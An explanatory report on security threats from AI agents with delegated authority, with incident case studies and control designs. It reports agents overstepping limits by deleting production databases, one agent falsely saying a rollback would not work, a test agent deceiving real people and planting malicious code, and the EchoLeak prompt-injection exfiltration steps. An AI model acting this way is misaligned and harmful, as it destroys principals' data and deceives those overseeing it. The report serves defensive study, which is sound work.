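# Threat classes for AI agents with delegated authority: capability misuse, data exfiltration, self-approval and policy drift

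## Delegated authority, four classes of harm and two kinds of control

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools over several steps. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, query databases, send email, change software and pay bills. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals.

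An agent does these things on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Its delegated authority is the set of acts that the principal has authorised it to perform for a given purpose. Its capabilities are the acts that its tools, credentials and network access make technically possible. Capability is usually wider than authority. For example, a password for a mail account lets the agent write to anyone, even if the principal meant it to write only to certain people.

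Agents with delegated authority can do harm in at least four ways: capability misuse, data exfiltration, self-approval and policy drift. Organisations respond with preventive controls, which stop an act before it takes effect, and detective controls, which reveal an act as it takes effect or afterwards.

### How a tool call reaches a real system

A language model produces text. For that text to move money, other software has to act on it. Booth and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a loop in which the agent takes in instructions, fetches further material from other sources, processes the results, perhaps acts, and returns a response. A single payment might travel like this:

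1. The program around the model sends it the task, a description of the available tools and the material to work on, in this case an invoice.
2. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and its arguments: the supplier, the amount, the bank account. No money has moved yet.
3. A policy gate, which is software outside the model, compares the request with the policy and allows, denies or holds it.
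4. If the gate holds the request, an approval step puts it to a person, whose answer goes back to the gate.
5. The payment tool attaches a credential and sends the request over the network, where a network filter can refuse any destination that the organisation has not listed.
6. The bank's system checks the credential and makes the payment. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step.

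A log runs alongside and records what happened at each point. It holds nothing up.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, places a permission check at the third step, after the software has broken the model's plan into concrete operations and before any of them runs. A deployment can omit this check. Without a gate and an approval step, the request passes directly from the model to the tool, and the only remaining check may be the bank's own. For this reason, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) insist in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* on keeping model output, agent decision and agent action separate. They also distinguish access control, which governs the data an actor may reach, from action control, which governs what it may do with its tools when it acts.

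The bank's check covers less than it appears to. Agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling them, which relies on OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. A valid token shows that somebody granted access, but not that this payment matches a real invoice. The other controls are also limited. A gate can check only the tool's name and arguments. A network filter can check the destination, but it cannot read encrypted content unless the organisation decrypts the traffic first. A human approver sees only what the approval request displays.

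### An accounts-payable agent

To compare the classes in a hypothetical example, a company has an agent handle supplier invoices. The head of finance has approved a policy with four rules for the agent, but the agent is able to do more than each rule allows.

| Activity | What the policy permits | What the agent is able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Invoices | Open any file in the finance folder |
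| Paying | Known suppliers, up to $5,000 an invoice | Pay any account, up to the available balance |
| Seeking approval | The finance controller approves anything larger | Read and send mail from the shared mailbox in which approvals arrive |
| Emailing | Suppliers already on file | Write to any address |

The company has also installed a policy gate that checks only the payment amount. It passes payments of up to $5,000 and holds larger ones until an approval message appears in the shared mailbox. It does not check the payee or the content of outgoing email.

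### Four classes and their tests

Capability misuse is an agent's use of a capability it holds for an act outside the authority its principal has delegated. Suppose the agent pays $1,800 to a firm that is not on the supplier file. The bank credential works for any account and the sum is under the limit, so the payment goes through without anyone breaking into a system. Deciding whether this is misuse requires knowing what the agent was authorised to do, and an instruction to "handle invoices sensibly" is too vague to settle that.

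Exfiltration is the movement of protected information through egress to a party not entitled to it. Egress is any path by which information can leave the agent's system, including web requests, email, file uploads and the lookups that turn a site's name into a network address. In the example, a supplier on file asks about a late payment, and the agent replies with a spreadsheet that also lists the prices and bank details of every other supplier. The agent is allowed to write to this supplier, so a filter on addresses would let the message pass. The reply is still exfiltration because the supplier is not entitled to the other suppliers' information. The problem predates language models by decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot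 release the data.

A consequential act is one for which the policy requires approval, usually because it is costly, public or hard to undo. Self-approval occurs when the approver of such an act is the agent that proposed it, or something that agent controls or can impersonate. For example, when the gate holds a $12,000 invoice payment, the accounts-payable agent sends a message reading "approved" from the shared mailbox, and the gate releases the payment. An approval is on file, so the procedure is formally complete. An agent that starts a second agent, tells it to approve, and cites the answer is also approving its own act. Splitting a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500 is misuse instead, because the agent avoids approval without forging it.

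Policy drift is a growing or unnoticed gap between the approved policy and the rules that software enforces or that the agent and staff follow. Comparing the policy with those rules can reveal drift before it causes a loss. For example, during a year-end backlog, an engineer raises the gate's limit from $5,000 to $50,000 and forgets to change it back. In March, the gate passes a $20,000 payment without referring it to the controller. The gate is working as configured, but the head of finance still believes the limit is $5,000, as would an auditor who read only the written policy.

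These are working definitions. No single published source appears to set out all four together, and published lists of agent threats use different categories. The classes can overlap. The $20,000 payment in March is evidence of drift, and it is also misuse because the approved policy never authorised it. Emailing the spreadsheet is exfiltration, and it is also misuse if the authority to email suppliers covered only emails about their own accounts. Someone recording an incident should therefore check it against all four definitions and note every one it meets.

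Some losses fall outside all four classes. If a known supplier sends a false invoice for $4,000 and the agent pays it, the company loses the money even though the payment was within the agent's authority, no information leaked, the policy required no approval and the rules in force were the approved ones. This is ordinary fraud against a payer, and the remedy is to check invoices against deliveries.

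### Cause and class

The same class of harm can have different causes. Suppose an agent pays $3,000 to an account that belongs to no known supplier. The model may have made an error, such as inventing an account number that was missing from the invoice. Or the invoice may have contained an instruction in tiny white type to use a new account. This is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. It works because the principal's instructions and the supplier's document both reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues locate the weakness at the point where trusted instructions meet untrusted outside data, since an attacker can hide commands in web pages, documents or email. A third possible cause, which involves no attacker, is the agent's pursuit of its goal. An agent told to clear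 every invoice by Friday may find that a supplier's listed account has closed and pay another account that looks plausible.

All three causes lead to the same request at the gate. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that either a hallucination (a model's confident invention) or an injected prompt can end in an irreversible chain of actions. A control that acts on the request can therefore work without knowing why the model made it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds a design on this idea. The design blocks the intended effects of injected text whenever they need authority that the agent lacks, and leaves detection of the text aside. The gate therefore has no basis for refusing an injected instruction to do something the agent may legitimately do, such as paying a known supplier three weeks early. Tallam argues for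 the design's security properties from its structure, without a formal proof, and leaves a test of the full system against a live agent benchmark to later work.

The cause of a harm still matters for estimating how often it will recur and for choosing a repair. An organisation can measure how often errors recur, but an attacker who meets a refusal tries something else. Better invoice templates may reduce invented account numbers but will do nothing about hidden text.

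### The confused deputy

The best-known account of a program misusing authority without ill intent is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the systems architect Norm Hardy. It tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both its operators and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which permission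 applied to a given file. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the operators later added the permission.

Hardy's remedy was to require whoever names a resource to hand over the right to use it in the same act. He called this right a capability, an older sense of the word than the one used above, which refers to what an agent is able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability in Hardy's sense as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. Under this scheme, a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal characterisation of freedom from such attacks, for programs in a defined language, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

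The accounts-payable agent is in the compiler's position. It has the company's authority to pay, and it reads documents from suppliers who lack that authority but can influence where the money goes. Tallam regards every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy, and proposes that each link in the chain should only narrow the authority it passes on. If the company holds a set of rights *C*₁, gives the agent *C*₂, and the agent passes *C*₃ to a helper, the helper can use only the rights that all three sets share, *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ *C*₃, less any that have expired. This limits the damage but does not quite remove the confusion, because a supplier's document can still influence how the agents use the remaining rights. Hardy's tickets dealt with that problem by tying each right to the party who named the target.

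### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers, and three of them bear directly on agents. The first, least privilege, gives every program and user only the privileges the job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the accounts-payable agent, this means a bank credential that pays only accounts on the supplier file and only up to $5,000, which would have blocked the $1,800 payment even with the thin gate. Least privilege narrows the gap between capability and authority. It is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program because nobody can list in advance every step an agent will need, and Booth and colleagues pose this as an open question. No credential closes the gap completely, because a bank can enforce a payee list but cannot check whether the goods arrived.

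Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they distrusted any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. In the example, if the agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank's website, it has a second route to the same money that the gate does not cover. If the gate works from a copy of the supplier file made in the morning, a supplier the company removed at noon can still be paid until night. Checking each act separately is also not enough, because each $4,500 payment on the split invoice passes on its own. Tallam criticises existing policy software for deciding each request independently of the last. A gate that kept a record of earlier acts could add up payments against one invoice, or block outside emails once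 the agent has read confidential files in the same session.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command. When different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Accountants apply the same principle to people and call it separation (or segregation) of duties. Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in May 2025 for managers in federal agencies, different people should authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the assets. GAO concedes that employees can defeat this arrangement by colluding. An agent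 that can reach both keys can defeat it more easily. In the example, the company meant the controller's message to be the second key, but left it in a mailbox the agent can write from.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control stops an act before it takes effect. For example, a gate compares the payee with the supplier file and refuses the $1,800 payment. A detective control reveals an act during or after its effect but does not itself stop it. For example, a clerk finds the payment when comparing the day's bank statement each evening with the invoices and the controller's approvals. A corrective control limits or reverses the effect once someone has found the act. In this case, finance would ask the bank to recall the $1,800 and would withdraw the agent's credential until the gate checks payees.

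The vocabulary comes from financial control. GAO divides controls into two kinds by timing, and its detective control must both discover an unintended event and correct it in time. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) lists three kinds, treating correction as a separate one that includes repairing whatever allowed the problem. Three kinds suit agents better, since a harm can be much easier to find than to undo. A log may show within a minute that the spreadsheet of bank details went to the wrong supplier, but the disclosure can't be reversed.

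Whether a control is preventive or detective depends on which act you judge it against, as the Comptroller's own example, which is close to accounts payable, shows. When an agency buys goods from a vendor, a supervisor's approval before the purchase is preventive. Accounting staff then compare the purchase order, invoice and delivery records before the agency pays. The Comptroller's office classes this comparison as detective, which is correct for the purchase, but the comparison is preventive for the payment if the payment waits for the result. An agent's approval step is likewise preventive if it holds the payment until the controller answers, and detective if the controller reviews the payment the day after it goes out, even if the button is still labelled "Approve".

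Detection also depends on records that the agent cannot alter. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed whether reliably recording a breach could substitute for preventing it. They compared this to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief gets the papers but leaves visible damage. They noted that computer systems rarely did this, because a clever attacker can undo logical damage and erase the traces. An accounts-payable agent that could edit its own payment log could erase traces in the same way.

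GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since they are generally more cost-effective, and to strengthen and speed up detection in the rare cases where they cannot use a preventive control. Fast detection matters more with an agent than with a clerk, because the accounts-payable agent can repeat the same wrong payment for every invoice in the queue between one evening's comparison and the next.

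## Capability misuse: a deleted production database and a test with live internet access

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application it was helping to build, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had forbidden any changes. Replit's customers build and host software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies. The case is a clear example of capability misuse because Lemkin's instruction was explicit and the agent had enough access to violate it.

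### The Replit deletion

Software teams normally experiment on a development copy of a database and keep the real records in a separate production copy. Replit at that time gave an application a single database for both purposes, and SaaStr wrote afterwards that its team had never imagined this. The agent could therefore run any command on the real records during ordinary development work, including commands that erase them.

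Lemkin had authorised much less. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. After nine days of work on the application, some database queries returned no results, and the agent responded by running destructive commands that erased 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

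The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no policy gate checked the agent's commands against it before they ran. SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze. The instruction, repeated eleven times, could influence which commands the model proposed but could not block any of them.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the records manually and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. SaaStr noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is consistent with both explanations. The false answer nearly prevented the recovery, so an organisation should not rely on an agent to say whether damage it caused can be reversed.

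Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post quoted by NDTV (2025) and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit now documents a separate production database for each published application. If the agent holds credentials only for the development database, this separation is a preventive control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Replit also improved its rollback system, which is a corrective control, and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. The mode blocks changes only while the user keeps the agent in it.

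### Two similar deletions in 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs free data courses as DataTalks.Club. He described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (published as alexeyondata) how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the courses' production systems on 26 February 2026. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a state file. The deletion took several steps:

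1. Grigorev put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file behind. With no list to consult, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as unbuilt and began to create duplicates.
3. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
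4. He copied the old Terraform archive, including its state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
5. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems.
6. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes what the state file lists. Grigorev saw this coming and let it proceed, because he thought the list contained only duplicates.

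The automated backups disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The other case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. By Crane's account, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

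In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine that carried the widest access Railway offers. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed that three months of data were gone, but Railway later recovered all of it.

Grigorev's setup, like Replit's, did not separate test work from live systems. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token also worked outside it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) relayed Crane's complaint that tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. Separating two databases gives little protection if the agent can access a credential that works for both.

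### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 122 runs, it told agents running on seven models to break into the simulated systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people and organisations.

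Two settings made this possible. AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
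|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, sent harmful files and deceptive messages to real people, and planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved using outside accounts and services and exposing a server with attack code to the public internet. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

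The nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43 amount to about 21 per cent, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI attributed most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

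The limits of the agents' authority were also less clear than in Lemkin's freeze. OpenAI explained that the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. But the prompt gave no rules for using the internet. Downloading a tool was plainly allowed, and opening an account with an outside service was arguable. Deceiving a stranger into running malicious code was outside any reasonable reading, because the prompt authorised attacks only on the named networks. For an agent with attack skills, the safe reading of such a grant is that every target it does not name is forbidden. AISI had not thought an explicit ban necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

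The first unsanctioned act took place on 25 July, about three days before AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July over unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm. General monitoring served as a detective control, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, along with finer network restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the lack of network restrictions more surprising than the attacks, which he thought were predictable with the filters off.

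### Mistaken acts and chosen acts

In all four incidents, the agent could do more than it was authorized to do. Badal Bhushan (2026) makes this point about AISI's runs in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. He distinguishes such "authority failures" from "containment failures", in which an agent defeats the barriers around it. AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had given them and never broke out of their isolated machines.

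The incidents differ in whether the harmful act served the agent's goal. Grigorev's agent was trying to delete duplicates but deleted the originals, which did not serve its goal. The Mythos 5 agent deceived people to get its code approved, which would have helped it complete the task. AISI found that the difficulty of the task contributed, and that a misconfigured prompt in some runs implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

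The distinction is not completely clean, because both agents seem to have misunderstood what they were acting on. The PocketOS agent chose to delete a volume to fix something else, but it appears to have been wrong about which systems used that volume. The Mythos 5 agent picked a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. AISI remains uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

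A confirmation step or a deletion lock can prevent a mistake, because the agent has no reason to look for a way around it. Grigorev switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and his Amazon account, but acknowledged that anyone with the right access can switch it off with a command. An agent with that access could do the same if it needed the deletion to reach its goal. A control against deliberate acts has to be one the agent can't change, and it has to cover other routes to the same result.

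### Credentials scoped to the task

A task-scoped credential permits only what one job requires. Tallam describes a permission by the resource it covers, the operation it allows, the constraints on that operation, and when it expires. For Crane's domain work, the resource would be PocketOS's domain settings, and the operations adding and removing domains. The constraint might be a list of permitted domain names, and the permission might expire at the end of the day. The token Crane had was long-lived and covered everything in the account.

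Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be scoped. Abdelwahab replied in effect that they could, since Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could restrict a project token to a single environment. He admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment would have blocked the deletion. However, the domain work presumably concerned the live service, and a token for the production environment might still have allowed the deletion, because Abdelwahab lists no token restricted to certain operations. The only option he describes with finer permissions is OAuth, which is intended for outside applications. Crane's job therefore needed limits on both the environment and the operations a token allowed.

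The PocketOS agent also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. An organisation that reviews only the permissions it assigns to an agent will miss any password or token in a file the agent can read. Bhushan recommends keeping reusable secrets away from the model. A separate program, often called a broker, holds them and attaches a short-lived credential to a request only after the request passes a policy check, so the model can ask for an action but has no credential to perform it another way.

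### Separate systems, expiry and limits

Separating test from production requires different data, credentials and administrative records. Replit separated the data. Grigorev's case shows that the records matter too, because a single state file determined what one command would destroy, and the agent could swap that file for another. He was considering separate Amazon accounts for development and production, which would prevent a command run with development credentials from touching the live database, whatever the state file listed.

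Tallam's scheme requires every permission to have an end time, which limits how long a credential can be used. An agent that passes a permission to a helper can shorten that time but cannot extend it. Long jobs need repeated renewals, each of which leaves a record. Expiry would probably have helped PocketOS, where the agent used a token left over from earlier work. However, a token with even a minute left would still have allowed the deletion, which took nine seconds.

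Spending and rate limits restrict the total effect of many actions. Suppose the accounts-payable agent from the earlier example may pay up to $5,000 per invoice, and an error sends every payment to the wrong account until a clerk checks the bank statement in the evening. If the agent makes 60 payments before then, the loss can reach $300,000. A daily spending limit of $40,000, enforced by the bank or the gate, would cap the day's loss at that amount however many payments the agent attempts. A limit of ten payments an hour would slow the loss and give the clerk more time, but without a spending limit the loss could keep growing until the clerk found the error.

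Such limits do little against a single catastrophic act. PocketOS lost its database through one request, so a limit on requests per minute would not have helped. Delaying permanent deletion is more useful in such cases. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which agents and scripts normally use, deleted them at once. Railway later extended the 48-hour delay to that interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The live service may still fail as soon as an agent deletes its volume, so the delay is only a corrective measure for the outage, but it prevents permanent data loss if someone notices and cancels the deletion in time.

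### Attenuation and a worked intersection

Agents often delegate work to other agents. Attenuation is the rule that authority may never widen along a delegation chain. Tallam writes this as *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ, where *K*ᵢ is the set of permissions held at one step and *K*ᵢ₊₁ the set held at the next. The effective authority is the intersection of these sets, less any expired permissions.

Suppose the finance controller asks a planning agent to pay the week's invoices. The planning agent decides which to pay and passes each payment to a paying agent, which has its own bank credential. The account contains $240,000.

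| Permission | Controller | Planning agent | Paying agent | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers on file | Up to $100,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $240,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| Pay any other account | No | No | Up to $240,000 | No |
| Add a supplier to the file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each payment is a pair made up of a payee and an amount. Let *S* be the set of suppliers on file and *A* the set of all bank accounts, which includes *S*. The permitted payments are then:

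- Controller: *P*₀ = *S* × (0, 100,000]
- Planning agent: *P*₁ = *S* × (0, 5,000]
- Paying agent: *P*₂ = *A* × (0, 240,000]

A payment belongs to the intersection only if all three sets contain it. The payee must therefore be in *S*, and the amount can be no larger than the smallest of the three limits:

*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ = *S* × (0, 5,000]

The gate blocks a $3,000 payment to an unknown account requested in a forged invoice, even though the bank credential would have worked. It also blocks a $12,000 payment to a known supplier, because the controller could make that payment but did not delegate that much authority. It allows a $3,000 payment to a known supplier whether or not the invoice is genuine.

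Time limits work the same way. If the controller's delegation ends at 18:00, the planning agent's grant to the paying agent ends at 17:00, and the bank credential lasts for 90 days, the paying agent has no effective authority from 17:00.

Applied strictly, Tallam's rule would reject this chain when the planning agent tried to create it, because the paying agent's set is larger than the planning agent's. If every delegation follows the rule, each set is contained in the one before it, so the intersection is the last set. Computing the intersection before each action is still worthwhile, because agents often arrive with service credentials issued for another purpose. OAuth alone does not guarantee the narrowing. Tallam points out that a service exchanging one token for another on a user's behalf may receive broader permissions than an intermediary in the chain held.

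To stop an agent from expanding its own permissions, each delegator signs the grant it makes, including the permissions and the expiry time. A later agent can add and sign a restriction, but altering an earlier grant invalidates that grant's signature. Tallam takes this idea from macaroons, access tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them.

The scheme has two weaknesses. First, a grant records the permissions the delegator held when making it, and later changes do not affect it. If the company removes the controller's payment rights at noon, a grant made that morning remains valid until it expires, which is a strong reason to keep expiry times short. Second, the scheme works only if the system that carries out the action checks the whole chain or accepts requests only from a gate that does. Railway's programming interface checked only the token, so computing the intersection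 elsewhere would not have protected the database if the PocketOS agent could still have presented that token directly.

### Sequences of permitted acts

Even a correct intersection normally applies to only one request at a time. Tallam criticises existing policy engines for this limit. If a rule allows each action in a sequence on its own, it allows the whole sequence, even when the combination is harmful.

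Grigorev's deletion is an example. Unpacking an archive is a normal file operation. The agent had permission to write files, so it could replace a state file. Running "destroy" was a plausible way to remove duplicates that Terraform had created. The production database was at risk only because replacing the state file changed what "destroy" would delete. The command's text would have been the same whether the state file listed six spare servers or the whole course platform, so a rule that checked only that text could not have distinguished the two cases.

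The social engineering in AISI's runs presents a similar problem. People open accounts on public code platforms, propose changes and comment on other people's proposals every day. A filter that allowed these operations would also have allowed one agent to perform them under different names to fake support for its own code.

The gate mentioned earlier, which records what the agent has done and read, addresses some of this. For spending, it needs only a running total. If the agent has spent *s* that day and the daily limit is *B*, the gate refuses a payment of *x* whenever *s* + *x* > *B*. The record has to cover every agent that can affect the same resource, since a per-session total resets whenever a new session starts. AISI's agents passed accounts and materials from one run to another, so a record limited to single runs would have missed part of the activity.

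Another approach is to check the combined effect before it happens. Terraform can produce a plan that lists everything a command would create, change or remove. A reviewer who saw the production database on a removal list could stop the command without following the steps that put it there. Grigorev now reads every plan himself and runs any destructive command by hand. This works for infrastructure because software can calculate the result in advance. Nobody can produce a comparable list for a series of messages to a stranger, so it is safer to deny the agent the ability to send them.

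### What narrow permissions cost

One objection to these controls is that they would make an agent too limited to be worth using. People delegate to agents because they can't foresee every step, so any permission they withhold may be one the job needs. AISI had a serious reason to allow internet access, since a test without it could underestimate what an attacker with the same model could achieve.

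None of the accounts above measures how many tasks an agent fails to complete when its permissions are narrowed. Tallam proposes judging safety and usefulness together, but reports only the speed of the policy engine. Its core reaches a decision in a few millionths of a second, so checking permissions need not slow an agent down noticeably.

The incidents give some idea of how the burden of restricting an agent varies. PocketOS would have lost no function it needed if its domain token had been unable to delete volumes, because managing domains never requires that. Separation would have cost Grigorev about $5 to $10 a month. Without it, he had a day-long outage and took on a support contract that added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill. The restriction he adopted afterwards takes more labour, because Claude Code no longer runs any Terraform commands for him. A credential confined to a separate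 development account might have let him keep much of the automation.

Some large organisations are accepting the drawbacks of tighter controls. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that several large and mid-sized banks were restricting their internal agents' credentials, system access, running time and workload, and isolating test environments from daily operations. One source said that the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models.

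The objection is strongest for open-ended work, where the person delegating cannot predict which permissions the agent will need. A reasonable compromise is to start with a narrow set and let the agent request more through an approval gate, with each added permission limited to the task and set to expire. Destructive operations are the easiest to withhold at the start. Most coding agents, including Lemkin's, could keep building an application without permission to delete its live records.

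## Exfiltration through egress: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could obtain an organisation's private data by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. Copilot read only material it was supposed to read, unlike the PocketOS agent, which had used a token that nobody gave it for the job.

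### How the data could leave

EchoLeak needed untrusted text coming in, private data within reach and an open channel outward. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe a sequence that amounts to this:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and puts what it finds, including the outsider's email, into the model's input.
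3. The model follows the instructions in the email, a case of prompt injection, and writes private details into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer requests that address automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but data could leave through the program that displayed its answers. A review of Copilot's tools alone would have missed this route. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the data at risk could include chat histories, Teams conversations and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint.

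### Severity, repair and exploitation

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), both scores are based on an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim, and that causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

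Aim found the flaw in January 2025, after about three months of studying how Copilot worked. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further problems emerged in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers had nothing to install.

No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Aim demonstrated the theft in its own research. However, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence here than it would be for an attack that was easier to detect, because the injected instructions also made Copilot hide their source.

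The security company Varonis later found similar flaws. One, called SearchLeak, exposed emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Another let attackers extract data through a crafted link, and Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

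### Permitted reads and permitted sends

An investigator looking for capability misuse checks whether each act was authorized. This reveals little in EchoLeak, because Copilot was meant to read the employee's mail, including mail from outside, search internal files and display an answer. The harm came from how these acts combined to pass information from an internal file to someone with no right to it. To find exfiltration, the investigator has to trace the information from its source to its recipient.

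Prompt injection can also cause misuse without exfiltration. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who makes a user's assistant email phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages disclose no protected information, but the user never authorised them.

A narrower token would have met all of PocketOS's needs. A mail assistant, however, needs to read outside mail, search internal files and show answers, so removing any of these permissions would stop it from doing part of its job. Controls on exfiltration therefore have to restrict combinations of actions as well as single ones.

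### Destination allowlists

A destination allowlist names the places where software may send data, and a filter blocks all others. The program that displayed Copilot's answers had such a list, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out through a Microsoft domain on the list.

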